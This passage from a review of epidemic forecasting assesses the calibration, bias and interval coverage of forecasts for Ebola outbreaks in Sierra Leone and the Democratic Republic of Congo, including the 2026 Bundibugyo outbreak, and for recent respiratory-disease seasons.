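The forecasts also tended to be too high. For the best variant (deterministic, with the rate held at its last value), the average bias was 0.13 one week ahead, 0.30 at three weeks and 0.44 at five. Roughly 56% of the predictive probability therefore lay above the outcome at one week, and 72% at five weeks.

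Funk and colleagues give two reasons why the forecasts were too high. Modelling the logarithm of the transmission rate allowed very high values, and the model had no downward trend, although actual transmission fell almost throughout. The missing trend is the more convincing reason, because their bias measure depends only on how much probability lies on each side of the outcome. A longer upper tail doesn't change that measure unless the middle of the forecast also moves up. The median estimate of R fell from 1.3 in early November to 0.9 in early December, so a forecast that held R at 1.3 for those four weeks would have predicted growth while the outbreak was starting to decline.

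### What the deterministic projections left out

The deterministic projections still included a lot of uncertainty, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the advice of King and colleagues to avoid deterministic forecasts. The fitted model was stochastic in every case, and each of the 5,000 projections started from its own number of infected people and its own transmission rate. One of the two deterministic methods that passed also let the transmission rate keep drifting. The deterministic projections left out process noise in infections after the forecast date and noise in reporting.

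In an outbreak of this size, process noise over the next few weeks adds much less uncertainty to the forecast than R does. Even with the complete data, the 90% credible interval for R in early November ran from 0.4 to 3.7. With 200 current cases, that range implies 80 to 740 cases in the next generation. If R were known to be 1.3 and offspring were Poisson, the 90% interval would be about 234 to 286 cases.

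That explains why leaving out process noise did no harm, but not why including it made calibration worse. The p-values can't identify the reason, because intervals that are too wide, too narrow or off-centre can all produce low ones. Funk and colleagues report bias and sharpness only for the best deterministic variant and three simpler models, and they don't discuss why the stochastic variants failed.

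Their figures allow a rough check of calibration. If a normal forecast is calibrated, its median misses the outcome by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The next table compares this expected error with the actual error for forecasts one week ahead. All values except the p-values, including the ranked probability score (RPS), are in cases per week.

| Model | p-value | Average spread | Expected error | Actual error | RPS |
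|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic projection | 0.26 | 91 | 73 | 42 | 31 |
| Autoregression (a standard time-series model) | 0.10 | 61 | 49 | 43 | 31 |
| Deterministic SEIR with constant transmission | 0.03 | 340 | 271 | 130 | 97 |
| No change from the current week | <0.01 | 41 | 33 | 47 | 35 |

The best projection's errors were little more than half as large as its spread implied, and the same was true at two and three weeks. Its forecasts were therefore probably too wide on average already, and adding noise would have widened them further. This is only an inference, because a few extremely wide forecasts could produce much of the gap between errors and spread, and the real distributions weren't normal.

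If this explanation is right, the good calibration was partly luck. Reported counts contain reporting noise, so a correct forecast has to include it. If removing the noise improves a forecast, the forecast probably has too much uncertainty somewhere else, and here the obvious candidate is the transmission rate. It would be better to estimate that rate more precisely and put the noise back.

King and colleagues wrote about models that leave out process noise in both fitting and forecasting. The SEIR model with constant transmission in the table is of this type, and it had the worst score and the largest errors. Its forecasts were the widest of all, so its fault was different from the overconfidence that King and colleagues found. With R fixed, the model could not follow the downturn, and the fit attributed the mismatch to noise.

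Deterministic projections are much less reliable when counts are small. In the outbreak of 2, 3 and 6 cases, process noise contributed 10.8 to the variance of the next generation's case count, and uncertainty about R contributed 13.0. Leaving out process noise makes the interval 26% narrower and, by the normal approximation, cuts its coverage from 95% to 85%. In the earlier example with 600 current cases and an R estimated from 90 infections, leaving it out makes the interval only 4% narrower. Deterministic projections also can't represent an outbreak dying out by chance, which is a serious omission when superspreading is strong.

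The autoregression matched the best projection's ranked probability score one week ahead and beat it at two weeks (43 against 50) and three weeks (53 against 81), although it showed evidence of miscalibration at those two horizons. Funk and colleagues would discard miscalibrated models before comparing scores, but at three weeks this would have left none of the models they tested.

### A branching process adjusted during an outbreak

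Worden, Wannier and colleagues (2019), in *Projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact*, also scored their forecasts while the outbreak was still going on. Officials had declared this Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. The first forecast used data up to 20 August, when there were 102 reported cases.

Their stochastic model is a branching process with negative binomial offspring ($k$ of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) and an average of 14.5 days between one case and the cases it causes. R declines steadily with the day $d$ of the outbreak:

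$$R(d)=R_{\text{initial}}\,e^{-\tau d}$$

The values of $R_{\text{initial}}$ and $\tau$ came from earlier Ebola outbreaks, excluding the first in each country, which left out the West African epidemic, by far the largest. Transmission could only fall in this model, whereas in the Sierra Leone model it could drift up or down. If R starts at 2 and $\tau$ is 0.01 per day, for example, R falls below 1 after 69 days and stays there.

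Worden and colleagues made their forecasts by simulating outbreaks from a single case, discarding those that didn't match the reported running totals, and continuing the remaining 320 to 330 into the future. For the first forecast, a simulation had to come within 4 cases of each reported total. As the outbreak grew, too few simulations matched, so they relaxed the rule in stages. By 25 February 2019, when there were 875 reported cases, a simulation could be up to 150 cases above any reported total or 15 below it.

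Among forecasts made one, two, four and eight weeks ahead, the one-week forecasts had the best logarithmic scores. Forecasts made just before cases surged in early October scored especially badly, but scores recovered once the data included the surge.

Worden and colleagues also ran a simple autoregression, which performed more consistently. The branching process scored better when its forecasts were accurate, but its distributions were narrower and sometimes missed badly. The score penalizes such misses heavily. Suppose two forecasters both expect 200 cases and issue normal distributions, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with 30. If 203 cases occur, the narrower forecast scores better by about 1.1 points. If 250 occur, it scores worse by 10 points, which cancels more than nine weeks of gains of that size.

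The relaxed matching rule also distorted the intervals. From the data of 25 February, the branching process gave a 95% interval of 874 to 1,105 total cases four weeks later, with a median of 955. But the simulated totals could differ by up to 165 cases on the day of the forecast, when the reported total was 875. Much of the interval's width could therefore reflect loose matching rather than uncertainty about the next four weeks. Adding each simulation's new cases to the reported 875 would have removed that part of the width.

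The forecasts of the outbreak's final size were a cleaner test, because the team had finished adjusting the model and didn't yet know the answer:

| Method | Median final size | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Branching process | 990 | 860 to 1,295 |
| Regression on past outbreaks | 953 | 882 to 1,136 |
| Gott's rule | 1,749 | 921 to 17,498 |

In *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves*, Chowell, Tariq and Hyman (2019) give 1,186 reported cases by 11 April, already above the regression's upper limit. Roosa and colleagues give 3,461 by 26 April 2020, 2.7 times the upper limit of the branching process.

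Gott's rule, the only method whose interval held, uses no epidemiology. It assumes that the share of the outbreak seen so far is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The chance that the final size exceeds $y$ is then $875/y$, or 25% for 3,461 cases. (Worden and colleagues label its interval as 95%, but the formula gives 90% for that range. The 95% interval is 897 to 35,000.)

One outcome isn't enough to show that Gott's rule forecasts well, and an interval that wide is of little use for deciding how many beds to order. Worden and colleagues note that the rule would be too pessimistic for outbreaks that are easy to control. They attribute their own model's failure to the assumption that transmission would decline as it had in past outbreaks. This outbreak had moved into a zone of armed conflict, where health workers couldn't trace most contacts. The model included process noise and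 superspreading, but these couldn't compensate for the assumption that the reproduction number could only fall.

### Growth curves for the same outbreak

The study by Roosa and colleagues begins with the resurgence of early 2019, when those forecasts failed. They made 29 weekly forecasts from 11 March to 23 September with six growth models and a "multi-model" method. This method starts with the simplest curve and switches to a more flexible one if the more flexible curve's intervals contain more of the past data. The intervals account for Poisson noise and uncertainty in the fitted parameters.

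The next table shows the coverage of the 95% intervals over the following four weeks, by phase of the outbreak:

| Phase | Forecasts | Multi-model method | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 4 | 69% | 56% to 100% |
| Fluctuation, to mid-June | 10 | 55% | 38% to 65% |
| Fluctuation, to late July | 6 | 88% | 0% to 100% |
| Decline | 9 | 81% | 8% to 81% |

Over the whole period, the multi-model method's intervals contained 83 of 116 weekly counts, or 72%. Overdispersion alone could produce this shortfall. By the formula that Němcová and colleagues' results follow, a variance of about 3.4 times the mean reduces the coverage of 95% Poisson intervals to 72%. But the curves also had the wrong shape much of the time, so overdispersion is probably not the whole explanation.

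A good fit to past counts did not indicate a good forecast. During the rise, all six models' intervals contained every past count, but five of the models missed between 19% and 44% of future counts. The sixth, a curve with six parameters, had intervals that contained every future count and averaged 207 cases in width. It produced only two forecasts, because the first fit had just five weekly counts, too few to estimate six parameters.

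The comparison with Worden and colleagues is loose because growth curves have no process noise that carries forward, and the two teams used different scores and different months. But both studies found that intervals failed when the trend changed. Roosa and colleagues also saw no decline in forecast uncertainty as the outbreak went on and more data came in. They say that none of their models would have anticipated the resurgence they chose as their starting point.

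### Outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

Most of the interval scores from the last two years are for winter diseases. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) scored 20 rounds of weekly forecasts from May to September 2025. For respiratory syncytial virus, 98.2% of the data fell inside the 95% intervals for the next 28 days. Because the forecasts overlap, the 20 rounds cover only about five separate periods. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that 90% intervals for the next 14 days often had close to 90% coverage. Coverage for influenza dropped in mid-November, when hospital admissions rose earlier than expected.

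These teams could learn from earlier winters and received hospital data on a regular schedule. The English influenza forecasts still performed worse at the start of the rise, which is the only part of an epidemic for which an early forecaster has data.

Comparable scores for small outbreaks seem very rare. *Spatio-Temporal Modelling and Forecasting of the Prolonged Measles Outbreak in Romania* scored its forecasts for the first three months of 2025 by mean absolute error, which doesn't test intervals.

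Far more forecasters worked on the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it did not stay small for long. Confirmed cases rose from 8 on 14 May to 2,073 two months later. According to *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (2026), the total reached 5,458 by 21 August, making it the second largest Ebola outbreak on record.

*How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, provides an early forecast. The combined prediction of 34 forecasters was 187 deaths in Ituri Province by the end of May, and the official figure was 301. Without the range around 187, readers cannot judge from this error whether the forecast was well calibrated.

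The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a branching process in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), with a target date of 22 August (CDC supplement, 2026). The team kept only simulated outbreaks that had their first death by 24 April and had reached an assumed number of deaths by 24 May. Because the number of deaths was uncertain, they tried 50, 100 and 200. With 50 deaths and 20% of patients isolated, the model gave a 65% chance of more than 20,000 cases. With 95% isolated, every simulation stayed below 10,000 cases.

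Nobody can score these projections properly, although their date has passed, because they are conditional on a level of isolation that no one measured and cover all cases, while the official total includes only confirmed ones. Africa's public health agency estimated that only 30% to 40% of cases were being detected, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*. On that estimate, the official total of 5,458 confirmed cases on 21 August corresponds to about 14,000 to 18,000 cases in all.

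The uncertainty about the starting point was just as large in June. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the European Union's disease control agency, quotes a 90% credible interval of 2,321 to 8,011 infections by 13 June, when there were 782 confirmed cases. The same analysis estimated R at between 1.29 and 3.06. After three generations, the higher value produces 13 times as many new cases as the lower one. ECDC concludes that many different epidemic courses fitted the data, and that the models disagreed mostly for this reason rather than because of their quality.

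In *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, a Congolese-led team (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) tested a Gompertz growth curve by fitting it to the data up to four different dates and forecasting the total for 14 July each time. All four forecasts were too low, but they share a target and most of their data, so together they are little more informative than a single forecast. The team also fitted the curves to running totals, which King and colleagues warn against, and did not have 8 of the 61 official reports.

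Mwenebitu and colleagues' scenarios for 14 January 2027 ranged from 2,435 to 10,839 confirmed cases. The highest continued the recent average of 47.6 new cases a day, which implies about 3,900 cases by 21 August. The actual total was 40% higher. A later count by Global.health (2026), which combines official and unofficial sources, is 11,407, so the outbreak has passed the highest scenario before its target date. Mwenebitu and colleagues had warned that the data couldn't determine the final size. When they removed a constraint on one of their curves, it fitted better and levelled off at more than 24,000 cases.

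*BVDOutbreakSize* (2026), from the epiforecasts group, which includes Funk, offers the most promising record for a future test. It is a renewal model with daily steps that combines suspected and confirmed cases, deaths, and cases exported to Uganda, and it forecasts each series one week ahead. The group archives every release with its input data, results and a reduced set of the model's samples. An evaluator could therefore compare each forecast, made only from the data available that day, with what happened. This is no longer possible for the district forecasts of 2014, which have been lost.
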